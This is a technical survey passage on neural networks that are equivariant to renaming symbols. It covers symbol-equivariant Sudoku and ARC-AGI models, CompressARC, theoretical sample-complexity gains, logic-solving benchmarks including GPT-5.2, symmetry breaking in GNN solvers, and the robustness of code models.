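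*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) gives the network a vector for every combination of cell and symbol, instead of one per cell. With I cells, K symbols and D numbers per vector, the state grows from D × I to D × I × K numbers. Each symbol has its own slice of the state, which plays much the same role as a stream.

All the digits share one learned vector, d. It marks the cells where a digit occurs. The symbol for a blank cell has its own vector, s, and every other entry is zero. Suppose the top row of a 4×4 Sudoku contains 3, a blank, 1 and another blank. The state starts out like this:

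| Slice | Cell 1 (3) | Cell 2 (blank) | Cell 3 (1) | Cell 4 (blank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | d | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank | 0 | s | 0 | s |

The network also adds information about each cell's position. Every layer then updates the state H in three steps:

- H′ = Norm(H + attention over positions)
- H″ = Norm(H′ + attention over symbols)
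- new H = Norm(H″ + m(H″))

Norm rescales each vector, and m is a small network that processes each vector separately. Attention over positions compares cells within one slice, which could show that a row already contains a 3. Attention over symbols compares slices within one cell, which could show that only one digit is still possible there. Finally, the network turns each vector into a single score, and the answer for each cell is the symbol with the highest score.

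The network is equivariant for the same reason as the Symbol-Invariant Transformer. Swapping 1 and 4 in the puzzle swaps their slices. Every slice uses the same weights, and attention over symbols doesn't depend on their order, so the slices stay swapped through to the output. A 16×16 puzzle needs more slices but no new parameters.

In the example row, the slices for 2 and 4 are identical, so the network couldn't tell those digits apart if neither appeared in the puzzle. But a puzzle with only one solution can't lack two digits, because swapping them in the solution would give another solution. If just one digit is missing, the network can still output it because its slice exists. The Symbol-Invariant Transformer couldn't, since it makes streams only for tokens in the input.

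### Choosing when to enforce the symmetry

Freinschlag and colleagues also trained a version with a different starting vector for each digit, which removes the guarantee of equivariance but keeps the extra axis. It completely solved 89.7% of 9×9 Sudokus, compared with 93.7% for the equivariant version. So exact equivariance helped, but the network could learn most of what it needed without it.

The result was reversed on mazes, where the version with separate vectors solved 88.8% and the equivariant version solved none. A maze uses different symbols for walls, open cells, the start and the end, and swapping walls with open cells produces a different maze. These symbols have fixed meanings, so they belong in N rather than I.

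ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, falls between the two. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply it to another grid. The rule may give colours particular roles, for example by turning every red square blue. But if someone swaps red and green in all the grids, the same swap applies to the rule, and the puzzle is equally good.

Freinschlag and colleagues therefore gave the network an extra learned vector for each colour in each kind of puzzle. All the colours start with the same vector, so the network is equivariant at first, but the vectors can become different during training. The proof of equivariance applies only to the network without these vectors. Swapping colours in the test grid alone can therefore change more than the colours in a trained ARC-AGI model's answer.

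### Streams compared with symbol slices

Both designs run one copy of the computation per symbol with shared weights, but the copies exchange information differently. In the Symbol-Invariant Transformer, all streams attend to one shared view. At an operator, that view contains only an average, so it doesn't show what each stream contributed. In the Sudoku network, the slice for 3 can attend directly to the slice for 5 in the same cell.

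This more direct exchange costs more when there are many symbols. The number of comparisons is

O(I²K + K²I)

where the first term comes from attention over positions and the second from attention over symbols. A 9×9 Sudoku has 81 cells and, with the blank, ten symbols. That makes 65,610 + 8,100 = 73,710 comparisons, about 11 times as many as for a network with one vector per cell. Most of them come from the first term, which has the same form as SL². With more symbols than positions, the second term would be the larger one, and Freinschlag and colleagues note that this could make their design impractical. The cost of the Symbol-Invariant Transformer has no such term, because each stream attends to a single shared view instead of to all the other streams.

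The two designs also treat fixed tokens differently. The Symbol-Invariant Transformer includes operators in every stream, so a formula with many kinds of operator needs no extra streams. The Sudoku network gives each special symbol its own slice. In the slice for 3, a blank cell and a cell containing 5 both start at zero, and the network has to use other slices to tell them apart. This is reasonable for Sudoku, where the blank is the only special symbol, but it would be wasteful for logic, where each operator would need its own slice. The Sudoku network also fills all the cells at once, whereas the Symbol-Invariant Transformer can write an answer of any length.

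These differences suggest that each design suits its own kind of problem, but neither study compares the two on the same task.

A score for every digit in every cell can also guide an exact solver. *G-RRM* (Bertram, Bhavnani and colleagues, 2026) used the scores to decide which digit a search program should try first. The program can still try the other digits, so a wrong guess by the network can slow the search but can't produce a wrong solution. On 9×9 Sudokus, a simple program that fills in cells and backs up when it gets stuck became 33.3 times faster in the median case. Highly optimised solvers gained less. Glucose became 1.70 times faster, and CaDiCaL showed no significant improvement.

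### CompressARC and the cost of treating colours differently

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built colour equivariance into a network called CompressARC. The network has 76,000 parameters and learns each ARC-AGI puzzle from scratch, using no other data. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle and solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles.

CompressARC's internal state has an axis for colours, and the network applies the same operations with the same weights to each colour. It passes information between colours in simpler ways than the other two designs do, for example by averaging over the colours and copying the average back to all of them. The order of the colours doesn't affect the average.

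Liao and Gu also had to decide which colours are interchangeable. They treat black separately because it's usually the background, so in effect it belongs in N. They leave colours that don't occur in a puzzle off the axis, because those colours almost never occur in the answer. The Symbol-Invariant Transformer likewise makes no streams for names absent from the input.

In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on which side of the grid it is on. The network's weights can't store this rule, because they treat all colours alike. CompressARC can store it in z, a random input with separate numbers for different colours. Training adjusts both the weights and the distribution of z, a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, to reduce

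KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy

The cross-entropy measures how badly the network reproduces the puzzle's grids. The KL term measures how much information z contains, and is zero when z is pure noise from the standard normal distribution N(0, I). The network can therefore treat colours differently only by storing information in z, which raises the KL term. To assign four of eight colours to four directions, it must pick one of 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 possibilities, which takes about 10.7 bits. Training favours such a rule only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the extra bits.

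For the box puzzle, only four of the 18 parts of z still contained information after training. One was a table that linked colours to directions. In some other runs, one of these four parts also lost its information, and the network then usually failed to find the right answer. The pressure to treat colours alike can therefore remove a distinction that the puzzle needs.

CompressARC also fails on puzzles that pair colours with one another, such as one where every red square becomes blue and every green one becomes yellow. This is probably because no part of its state has more than one colour axis, so it cannot store a table with an entry for each pair of colours.

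## How much invariant models gain on new names and more variables

A formula that uses five of ten available names has 30,240 renamed versions. An equivariant network that solves one version solves them all. A standard transformer has to learn their equivalence from examples, so it should need more data, though how much more depends on what else it has to learn.

### Savings from symmetry in theory

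Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculated the saving for one learning method. Kernel ridge regression predicts a number for a new input by adding up contributions from the training examples, which depend on how similar each example is to the input. Suppose the right answer stays the same under a finite group G of transformations, such as reorderings of the input, and the method has this symmetry built in. After n training examples, the expected error on new inputs, beyond what noise makes unavoidable, is at most proportional to

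(σ² / (|G|·n))^(s / (s + d/2))

Here |G| is the number of transformations, σ² is the variance of the noise in the training answers, d is the dimension of the input space, and s measures how smooth the function is. Since |G| multiplies n, each example counts as |G| examples. If the input is five items whose order doesn't matter, |G| is 5! = 120. With s = d, the exponent is 2/3, so the symmetry cuts this error bound by a factor of 120^(2/3), or about 24. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

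The theorem assumes that inputs are points in a continuous, bounded space and that the answer varies smoothly between them. Neither assumption holds for logical formulae. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) also shows that, in a similar setting, the gain approaches |G| only as the number of examples grows, so the full saving requires a lot of data.

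Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) proved a different result that applies to any model, including a neural network. In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, they split a model's prediction into an equivariant part and a remainder. The equivariant part comes from averaging over all transformed versions of the input, as in the earlier argument about random renaming. Dropping the remainder lowers the expected squared error by exactly the remainder's average squared size, so making a model equivariant in this way always helps unless it is equivariant already.

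This requires the true function to have the symmetry and every renaming of an input to be equally likely. Ordinary code violates the second condition, since `total` is a far more common name for a sum than `filename`. Averaging over all names could therefore raise the error on ordinary code for a model that works well with common names and badly with strange ones.

For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi calculated the size of the gain. With d inputs and n > d + 1 examples, it is

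σ² · A / (n − d − 1)

where A is the number of dimensions that the symmetry removes from the space of possible models. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, all d weights must be equal. That leaves one free number instead of d, so A = d − 1. With ten inputs, 30 examples and σ² = 1, the gain is 9/19, or 0.47. Ordinary regression has an error of 10/19, or 0.53, beyond the noise, so the symmetry removes nine tenths of it.

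The tenfold drop in error is large, but far smaller than the 3,628,800 possible orderings of ten inputs. A linear model has only ten weights to learn, so it doesn't need an example of every ordering. The number of renamings alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much less data an invariant model will need.

### Training data with a fixed order of names

Işık and Li compared four methods on the same logic problems: a standard transformer, the same transformer with random renaming during training, random codes, and streams. The training formulae had at most 35 tokens and five propositions.

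Işık and colleagues introduced an experiment in which the propositions in the training data are renamed so that they always first appear in the solution in the same order. If that order is alphabetical, the formula c ∧ ¬b with the solution `c1b0` becomes a ∧ ¬b with the solution `a1b0`. The logic is unchanged, but a network can now learn which name to write first without reading the formula. This habit fails on the test problems because they keep their original names.

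| Training data | Method | Propositional logic | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard transformer | 95.62% | 98.23% |
| Fixed order | Standard transformer | 41.57% | 34.13% |
| Fixed order | Random renaming | 93.85% | 97.96% |
| Fixed order | Random codes | 93.25% | 95.94% |
| Fixed order | Streams | 98.03% | 98.24% |

The standard transformer lost more than half its accuracy on both tasks. The fixed order does not affect the other three methods, because particular names carry no information in their training. Işık and colleagues point out that training the first two of these on the original data would amount to retraining them with different random draws.

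This experiment shows how badly a standard transformer can go wrong, but not how much an architecture gains when the data are unbiased. Comparing the streams with the standard transformer trained on the original data is a better way to measure that gain. On propositional logic, the streams reduced the share of wrong answers from 4.38% to 1.97%. On LTL there was practically no difference.

The architecture's advantage over random renaming follows the same pattern. Streams made about two thirds fewer errors on propositional logic, but on LTL they were only 0.28 points ahead, a lead that another training run might reverse. Random renaming takes a few lines of code and works with any network, and it seems good enough for LTL when there is plenty of data and there are no new names.

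### A tenth of the data

Işık and Li also cut the training set from 800,000 examples to 80,000, without fixing the order of the names. The table gives accuracy and, for formulae with five propositions, alpha-covariance:

| Method | Propositional, accuracy | Propositional, alpha-covariance | LTL, accuracy | LTL, alpha-covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 63.26% | 0.53 | 87.47% | 0.86 |
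| Random renaming | 57.48% | 0.95 | 89.50% | 0.98 |
| Random codes | 55.23% | 0.90 | 87.32% | 0.94 |
| Streams | 70.43% | 1 | 93.46% | 1 |

On propositional logic, random renaming made the model much more consistent but less accurate. Perhaps the network had to use much of its training to fit many versions of each formula. Streams cover every version automatically, so they gain the consistency without this extra training.

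The architecture's lead over random renaming on LTL was almost four points, up from 0.28 with the full training set.

On these tasks, equivariance still reduced the data needed by less than a factor of ten, well below the factor of 120 that the 120 possible orderings of five interchangeable names might suggest. With 80,000 examples, streams solved 70.43% of propositional problems, while the standard transformer solved 95.62% with 800,000. Streams were also almost five points behind on LTL.

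One reason is that most of what the network must learn, such as what "exclusive or" means or how nested operators combine, does not depend on names. Another is that the original formulae were generated at random, so no name is tied to a particular role. A standard transformer can learn much of the symmetry from such data. With the full training set, its alpha-covariance at five propositions was 0.76 on propositional logic and 0.92 on LTL. It would probably learn much less of the symmetry from human-written code, where names and roles correlate.

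### From five propositions to ten

In a harder test, Işık and Li kept the same limits on the training formulae but tested on formulae with up to ten propositions and 50 tokens. They used at most 100 formulae for each combination of length and number of propositions.

Streams solved 95.05% of the propositional problems, while random codes solved 77.70% of the same test set in the earlier study by Işık and colleagues. On LTL, streams scored 90.47% and random codes 90.76%. The LTL comparison is rough because Işık and Li found that the original training set had only one formula with no propositions and relatively few with one proposition. They added more such formulas and retrained all their LTL models, after which all the methods had similar accuracy.

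A standard transformer trained on formulae with up to ten propositions solved 87.87% of propositional validation formulae from that range. Streams solved 97.63%, although they had trained on formulae with at most five propositions. Giving the standard transformer a larger feed-forward layer didn't help.

**Why the gain depends on the logic.** The cause again seems to be operators such as "exclusive or", which occur only in the propositional formulae. Take

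a ∧ (a xor b) ∧ (b xor c) ∧ (c xor d)

Since a is true, b must be false, so c must be true and d false. A network that confuses two names anywhere along this chain gets a wrong answer. With ten propositions, the network has more names to confuse and longer chains to follow.

An LTL solution, by contrast, may contain logical expressions, so a network can sometimes copy part of the formula into it. For X(a ∧ ¬b), it can write 1, which allows anything, for the first step and a ∧ ¬b for the second. The hard part is finding the right step, and invariance to renaming doesn't help with that. Copying new names is also fairly easy for all these methods. When Işık and Li had them copy long strings with characters outside the training vocabulary, none made any errors.

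Training on small formulae saves time as well as data, because the time software takes to solve each training formula grows roughly exponentially with its length and number of propositions. Işık and colleagues needed 2 hours and 21 minutes on a machine running 56 threads to generate 100,000 LTL formulae of 50 tokens with up to ten propositions.

Random codes and streams differ more in consistency than in LTL accuracy. Streams have an alpha-covariance of 1 whatever the number of propositions. Random codes had an alpha-covariance of about 0.98 on LTL formulae within the range of the training data, but on the larger test formulae it was 0.54 with three propositions and 0.28 with ten. Işık and colleagues used 120 renamings of each formula, so 0.28 corresponds to about 86 different answers. Yet random codes solved over 90% of the larger formulae, so most of these different answers must have been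 right.

### Accurate but inconsistent answers from GPT-5.2

The general-purpose model GPT-5.2 was even more inconsistent, and on propositional logic it was also the most accurate. Işık and Li gave it four solved examples and then the test problems:

| | Propositional logic | LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99.73% | 86.83% |
| Same as the reference solution | 25.60% | 35.93% |
| Alpha-covariance, three propositions | 42.97% | 81.76% |
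| Alpha-covariance, four propositions | 29.87% | 82.97% |
| Alpha-covariance, five propositions | 1.03% | 77.56% |

An alpha-covariance of 1.03% means about 119 different answers to 120 renamings of a formula. A model can vary its answers this much and still be right nearly every time because most formulae have many solutions. For example, a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e is true for 31 of the 32 ways to assign truth values to its propositions. An answer may also leave some propositions out, so `c1` alone is correct. About three quarters of GPT-5.2's propositional answers were correct but differed from the reference solution.

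Some of the inconsistency may come only from the order in which variables are written. Suppose a model lists variables alphabetically in its answers, and the formula is a ∧ b. Its answer is `a1b1`. If we rename a to d and b to c, it answers `c1d1`, which becomes `b1a1` when we undo the renaming. The solution is the same, but a text comparison would count it as different.

If a model always assigned the same values to all the propositions but wrote them in alphabetical order, then with five names available it would score 92% on such a comparison with three propositions, 81% with four and 0% with five. This would explain why GPT-5.2's score dropped so sharply at five, but not why it was already low at three.

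The table's accuracy and alpha-covariance figures for GPT-5.2 also come from different settings. Işık and Li measured accuracy on about 3,000 problems with a medium amount of step-by-step reasoning. To save money, they measured alpha-covariance on only 100 problems with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.2 might have been more consistent with reasoning turned on.

On the larger formulae, with up to ten propositions, GPT-5.2 solved 99.49% of the propositional problems and 81.45% of the LTL problems. It did better than streams on propositional logic but worse on LTL. Some of the LTL failures may be formatting errors, because the researchers enforced a valid format only for propositional logic. GPT-5.2 is also about a year old, so its LTL score may be a poor guide to how current models perform.

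GPT-5.2 is much slower, however. It took an average of 37 seconds per LTL problem, while streams take about 5 milliseconds for a propositional problem with ten propositions. Since software can check each answer, it's reasonable to let the small model try several times. At least one of its ten best answers was right for 99.03% of the propositional problems, and at least one of its 25 best was right for 99.54%.

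Renaming also did GPT-5.2 little harm in a small test on another kind of logic. In *INDUCTION* (2026), language models had to find a formula in first-order logic that fits given examples. When the researchers replaced names like P and Q with Foo and Bar, GPT-5.2 went from 20 right answers out of 30 to 22 and Gemini 3 went from 12 to 10, changes that could easily be due to chance.

### Sudokus of other sizes

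In a Sudoku, a larger grid brings new symbols with it. Freinschlag and colleagues trained their symbol-equivariant network on 1,000 9×9 puzzles, each in about 1,000 altered versions, and tested it on other sizes without further training. They compared it with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which have a separate embedding for each digit. The table shows how many puzzles each network solved completely:

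| Grid | HRM | TRM | Symbol-equivariant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0% | 0% | 95.46% |
| 9×9 | 63.53% | 71.94% | 93.73% |
| 16×16 | can't run | can't run | 0% |
| 25×25 | can't run | can't run | 0% |

The equivariant network could process the new symbols in larger grids, but this wasn't enough to solve any of the 216 puzzles with 16×16 cells or the 42 with 25×25. It filled in 51.95% of the empty cells correctly in the 16×16 puzzles and 31.49% in the 25×25 puzzles. Random guessing would get about 6% and 4%, so some of what the network had learned carried over to larger grids. But a method that only ruled out digits already in the same row, column or box would also beat random guessing.

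On the 4×4 puzzles, the equivariant network did very well, while HRM and TRM failed completely. All three networks had trained on the digits 1 to 4, so new symbols can't explain the difference. The equivariant network encodes a cell's row and column, while the versions of HRM and TRM in this test number the cells in one sequence. The cell below a given cell comes nine places later in a 9×9 grid but four places later in a 4×4 grid, so HRM and TRM may have learned the wrong distances.

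Equivariance also explains only part of the lead on 9×9 puzzles. A version with a different starting vector for each digit still solved 89.7%, so most of the advantage over TRM's 71.94% must come from something else, such as the extra axis for symbols or the training settings. The settings matter a lot, since the equivariant network solved only 68.4% with TRM's hyperparameters and position encoding, and TRM reached 79.4% with another rule for ending training on a puzzle.

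All three networks solved more of the 9×9 puzzles when Freinschlag and colleagues raised the number of refinement steps at test time from 16 to 128. The equivariant network then solved 98.84%, TRM 79.78% and HRM 68.15%.

Other networks have since done as well without treating the digits as interchangeable. The graph network in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) reached about 99% on the same 9×9 benchmark with only 16,000 parameters, compared with two million for the equivariant network. Its connections show which cells share a row, column or box. It has a learned vector for each given digit, so it isn't equivariant by design. For 9×9 Sudoku, encoding which cells constrain one another seems at least as useful as encoding the symmetry between digits.

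### Less augmentation on ARC-AGI

On the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, the symbol-equivariant network was no more accurate than the best comparable network, but needed far fewer altered copies of the training puzzles. HRM and TRM rely on about 1,000 versions of each puzzle, many with the colours swapped. Freinschlag and colleagues used only eight, made by rotating and reflecting the grids. Each network had two attempts at every test puzzle:

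| | HRM | TRM | Symbol-equivariant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | 7 million | 2 million |
| Versions of each training puzzle | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | 8 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (400 puzzles) | 40.3% | 44.6% | 45.3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (120 puzzles) | 5.0% | 7.8% | 7.1% |

The differences between TRM and the equivariant network are too small to mean anything. On ARC-AGI-2, 0.7 points is less than one puzzle.

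Ten colours can be permuted in about 3.6 million ways, so 1,000 versions cover only a tiny fraction of them. TRM still performed about as well as the equivariant network with these, which suggests that a network can learn most of a symmetry without many examples of it. The equivariant network trains on a smaller set but uses more computation per puzzle.

Freinschlag and colleagues also changed TRM step by step into their own network. With their training settings and smaller size, but without the axis for colours, TRM solved 32.3% of ARC-AGI-1. Adding that axis and the shared starting vector raised this to 45.3%. The 13-point gain probably overstates the value of equivariance, since TRM works much better with its own settings. Still, it suggests that a small network trained on few altered puzzles benefits from built-in symmetry.

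## What renaming invariance does not solve

Renaming the variables in an equivariant model's input renames them in the same way in its answer. This guarantee doesn't cover other changes to the input, and some tasks require answers that an exactly equivariant model can't give.

### Inventing a new name

Writers often introduce variables that weren't in the problem. A proof that the square of an even number is even might begin by writing n as 2k, although the claim doesn't mention k. A programmer might replace the first function below with the second, to avoid doing the same addition twice:

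```python
def f(a, b):
    return (a + b) * (a + b)

def f(a, b):
    c = a + b
    return c * c
```

The name `d` would have worked as well as `c`. An exactly equivariant model must give both names the same score, because swapping two unused names leaves the text so far unchanged.

A model that is invariant to renaming gives every unused name the same probability. The tie is harmless, since the software can pick any of the tied names, but splitting the probability between them can cause errors. Suppose the model gives a total probability of 60% to writing a new name, and 50 names are unused. Each gets only 1.2%, so software that always picks the most likely token will choose the existing name `a` over any of them if `a` has a probability of 5%. One remedy would be a fixed token that means "a new name", which could get the whole 60%. Ordinary software would then replace it with any unused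 name.

The Symbol-Invariant Transformer has no stream at all for a name that isn't in the input. Işık and Li therefore consider writing code and constructing proofs to be outside its scope for now. They suggest keeping a reserved pool of streams for new symbols, but don't report trying it. With c and d in reserve, the streams for `a + b` would be

| Stream | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
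|---|---|---|---|
| a | A | + | P |
| b | P | + | A |
| c | P | + | P |
| d | P | + | P |

The streams for c and d are identical, so the two names get the same score. Once the software picks c, the answer contains A in the stream for c and P in the stream for d, so the model can tell them apart from then on. The reserve streams would also affect the averages that determine the scores of fixed tokens, so the model would probably need to train with them.

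Neither remedy produces good names. If `total` and `filename` are both unused, an equivariant model can't rank `total` above `filename` as the name for a sum, although most readers would. A model trained to restore missing names, such as DOBF, could choose readable names afterwards.

### Variables with the same role

New names tie because swapping them doesn't change the input. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) proves the general rule that the output of an equivariant function has every symmetry that its input has. Variables that occur in the input can tie for the same reason, which can make a correct answer impossible.

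The formula a xor b can be represented as a graph in which the xor node has unordered edges to a and b. Both variables start with the same vector and get the same message from xor in every round of message passing, so their vectors remain identical. The network therefore has to make both variables true or both false, and neither choice satisfies the formula.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Variable Dependency in GNN-based SAT Solving*, trained graph networks on ten tiny circuits with this property. Two earlier designs, NeuroSAT and DG-DAGRNN, solved none of them, even though they were tested on the same circuits they were trained on. A new design, AsymSAT, solved all ten. After message passing, it processes the variables in sequence with a recurrent network, so the value of b can depend on the value of a.

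AsymSAT also solved over 90% of random problems with three to ten variables, compared with about 60% for NeuroSAT. Ties probably explain only part of this lead. AsymSAT trained on complete solutions, while NeuroSAT trained only on whether each problem had one. NeuroSAT also had only 8,000 training problems here, although its developers reported that it needs about ten million. On problems with 80 variables, both networks solved about 5%.

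In a sequence, word order can distinguish two variables that are otherwise interchangeable. Swapping a and b in `xor a b` gives a different sequence, `xor b a`. Equivariance requires only that a model that answers `a1b0` to the first answers `b1a0` to the second. The Symbol-Invariant Transformer can solve this formula because its two streams, `xor A P` and `xor P A`, are different. AsymSAT's recurrent network also relies on order, since it has to process one variable before the other. In both cases, the solution can depend on an order that has no logical meaning.

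Random marks can break the tie without using the order. If the node for a starts with the mark 1 and the node for b with the mark 2, the network can learn to set the variable with the lower mark to true.

In *When GNNs meet symmetry in ILPs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on integer linear programs, which are problems of finding the whole numbers that minimise some quantity within given limits. About 32% of the problems in a widely used collection have some symmetry. In bin packing, for example, the bins are identical, so exchanging the contents of two bins gives an equally good solution. The researchers proved that an equivariant network gives symmetric variables equal values. They then compared three versions of a graph network: one without marks, one with a random number for each variable, and one that numbered the variables at random within each symmetric group.

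The table gives each version's total error on the 50% and the 90% of variables it was most certain about. For yes-or-no variables, the error is the number of wrong values.

| Problem | Variables counted | No marks | Random number for each | Numbered within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | 50% | 4.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| | 90% | 9.5 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Balancing loads across bins | 50% | 50.6 | 15.9 | 8.6 |
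| | 90% | 91.1 | 80.2 | 75.7 |
| Assigning orders to steel slabs | 50% | 57.7 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| | 90% | 113.9 | 80.0 | 51.1 |

Numbering variables within groups helps because the network has fewer combinations of marks to learn. Four variables have 4! = 24 possible numberings, but only 2! × 2! = 4 if they form two symmetric pairs and are numbered within each pair. Software has to find the groups first.

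Random marks can also make the training examples contradict one another. Suppose the stored solution to a xor b is a = 1, b = 0. This example trains the network to make the variable with the lower mark true when that variable is a, but false when it is b. Over many draws, the best prediction is 50% for each variable, so the two are tied again. Chen and colleagues avoided this by having the training software replace a stored solution with an equivalent one closer to the network's prediction. Yan and colleagues doubt that random starting vectors help, perhaps because they trained on one fixed solution per problem.

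Ties can also make yes-or-no answers wrong. Suppose six variables form a ring and each must differ from its two neighbours. Alternating true and false solves this. If the variables instead form two separate rings of three, there is no solution. But in both graphs every variable is connected to two xor nodes and every xor node to two variables, so a graph network that starts all the variables with the same vector must give the same answer to both problems.

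Random marks let the network detect whether a path returns to its starting point after three variables or six. *On Representing Mixed-Integer Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks* (2022) proves that graph networks with such marks can represent whether a mixed-integer linear program has a solution, because with probability one every node gets a different mark. But using one fixed set of marks, though efficient, limits the network to problems of one size, and drawing several sets for each problem can make training difficult.

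The marks also make the answer random. *MILP-SAT-GNN* (2025) uses them to decide satisfiability, and the probability of each answer still doesn't depend on how the graph is written down, much as with random codes. *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking* develops a general approach that requires the distribution of answers to be equivariant, but not each individual answer. For a xor b, the model could give a probability of 50% to a = 1, b = 0 and 50% to a = 0, b = 1. Swapping the names leaves this distribution unchanged, and every answer drawn from it is correct. The model has to draw whole solutions, because if it drew each variable separately with a probability of 50%, half the answers would be wrong.

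### Hundreds of variables

The Symbol-Invariant Transformer was practical with ten propositions, but its computation grows as SL², and longer programs tend to increase both S, the number of variables, and L, the number of tokens. A program twice as long with twice as many variables takes eight times as much computation. A file with 4,000 tokens and 200 variables would need 200 × 4,000² = 3.2 billion comparisons for each attention step within the streams, compared with 16 million in an ordinary transformer. Işık and Li therefore use "open-vocabulary" to mean more names than in training, not an unlimited number.

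Canonical renaming and graphs seem more practical for large programs, despite their other drawbacks.

### Names that have to stay the same

All these methods need someone to specify which tokens are interchangeable. In `prices.append(4)`, `prices` is a local variable and can be renamed, but `append` is a method of Python's lists, so renaming it causes an error.

Even local names aren't always safe to change. According to *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026), which describes a training method that uses renaming, variable names have no effect on what a program does in Java, C, C++ or Python. That is nearly always true, but Python has exceptions. The tutorial *8.5. locals and globals* explains that a program can fetch a variable's value by giving its name as a string:

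```python
def lookup(key):
    price = 3
    stock = 8
    return locals()[key]
```

Here `lookup("price")` returns 3. If we rename the variable `price` to `var0`, the call fails. If we instead swap the names `price` and `stock` throughout the function, the call returns 8 with no error message. Changing the string in the call too would fix this example, but the string might come from a file or user input.

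Names can also appear in a program's output. alexwlchan's *Python's f-strings support = for self-documenting expressions* shows that if `x` is 42, the expression `f"{x=}"` produces the text `x=42`. Renaming `x` to `y` changes the output to `y=42`.

Shen and colleagues excluded cases like these from Face/Off and checked that nothing else in each program's structure had changed. Comments and descriptions are harder to handle, because a word such as "count" may refer to a variable or be ordinary English. When they renamed a function, they also changed exact mentions of it in the description, but they left parameter names and other words alone.

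They also hid the names of outside functions without breaking the program. A line such as `var0 = len` gives the function a new local name, which the rest of the code can then use. This lowered accuracy at matching descriptions to programs by a further 2 to 4 points in all four models, compared with anonymous code that had a similar but useless line added. The original name still appeared once, in the added line, so hiding it completely might have lowered accuracy further. A model that treated all outside names as interchangeable would lose the information they carry, and usually couldn't recover it from the code it was given.

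Some programs have several kinds of interchangeable names, such as names for variables and user-defined types. Işık and colleagues note that random codes extend easily to several sets of interchangeable tokens, but someone still has to assign each name to the right set.

### Rewrites other than renaming

In the running-sum function, `total = total + price` and `total += price` do the same thing when the prices are numbers. Numbering the variables gives `var1 = var1 + var2` and `var1 += var2`, which still differ. No alpha-renaming turns one line into the other, so an equivariant model can treat them quite differently.

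In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how much such rewrites affect *clone detectors*, which judge whether two pieces of code do the same job. They rewrote one program in each pair using 51 behaviour-preserving rules, including renaming variables, replacing 5 with 2 + 3, converting loops, swapping independent statements and adding useless code. They ran 1,165 of the rewritten programs alongside the originals and found no differences in behaviour.

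The table shows some F1 scores before and after applying all the rules, on Java programs from Google Code Jam and C programs from OJClone. F1 is high only if a detector finds most clones and is usually right when it reports one.

| Detector | Code Jam, original | Code Jam, rewritten | OJClone, original | OJClone, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 94.1 | 19.9 | 99.7 | 52.9 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.8 | 11.8 | 99.3 | 64.9 |
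| ASTNN | 93.0 | 28.8 | 97.2 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 73.2 | 93.9 | 91.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.5 | 57.6 | 96.5 | 82.6 |
| Jev | 99.8 | 91.4 | 93.6 | 92.5 |

The last three are general models that judged the pairs from a prompt, without special training for clone detection. They mostly held up better than the specialised networks.

Renaming was one of the 51 rules, so it may have caused some of these losses, but Xu and colleagues also tested groups of rules separately:

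- **Constants.** On OJClone, rewriting constants did more harm than rewriting any other part of the code, for all nine specialised detectors tested. CodeBERT lost 24.7 points and GraphCodeBERT lost 14.1.
- **Added or removed code.** Adding and removing useless code cost CodeBERT 74.3 points on Code Jam.
- **Loops.** Converting `for` loops to `while` loops cost ASTNN 69.8 points on Code Jam but cost CodeBERT only 0.9.
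- **Order.** Swapping independent statements, operands or declarations changed F1 by less than one point in 27 of 29 tests, and never by more than 2.1.

So renaming invariance gives no guarantee about reordering, but these detectors hardly needed one.

Invariance to renaming is unusually easy to build into a network. Renaming permutes a fixed set of symbols, so an architecture can give each symbol its own stream, and renaming then only swaps the streams. Other rewrites are harder to build in. Useless code can be added without limit, so one program has infinitely many versions. Other rewrites depend on the context. For example, converting a `for` loop to a `while` loop usually means moving the line that updates the counter to the end of the loop. If the loop contains `continue`, which jumps to the next iteration, the program will then skip the update and may never stop.

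Program equivalence is *undecidable*, which means that even in principle, no procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Given any program P, we can write one function that runs P, discards its result and returns 0, and another that returns 0 immediately. The two functions are equivalent exactly if P stops, so a procedure that could always decide equivalence could also decide whether P stops.

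A network that gives all programs the same vector is invariant to every rewrite, but useless. No network can give two programs the same vector exactly when they are equivalent, because comparing the vectors would then decide program equivalence, which is undecidable. Software can decide alpha-equivalence, however, by converting two lambda terms to de Bruijn indices and checking whether the results are identical. It can also decide whether two propositional formulae are equivalent by trying every assignment of truth values, but ten propositions have 1,024 assignments and 30 have over a billion.

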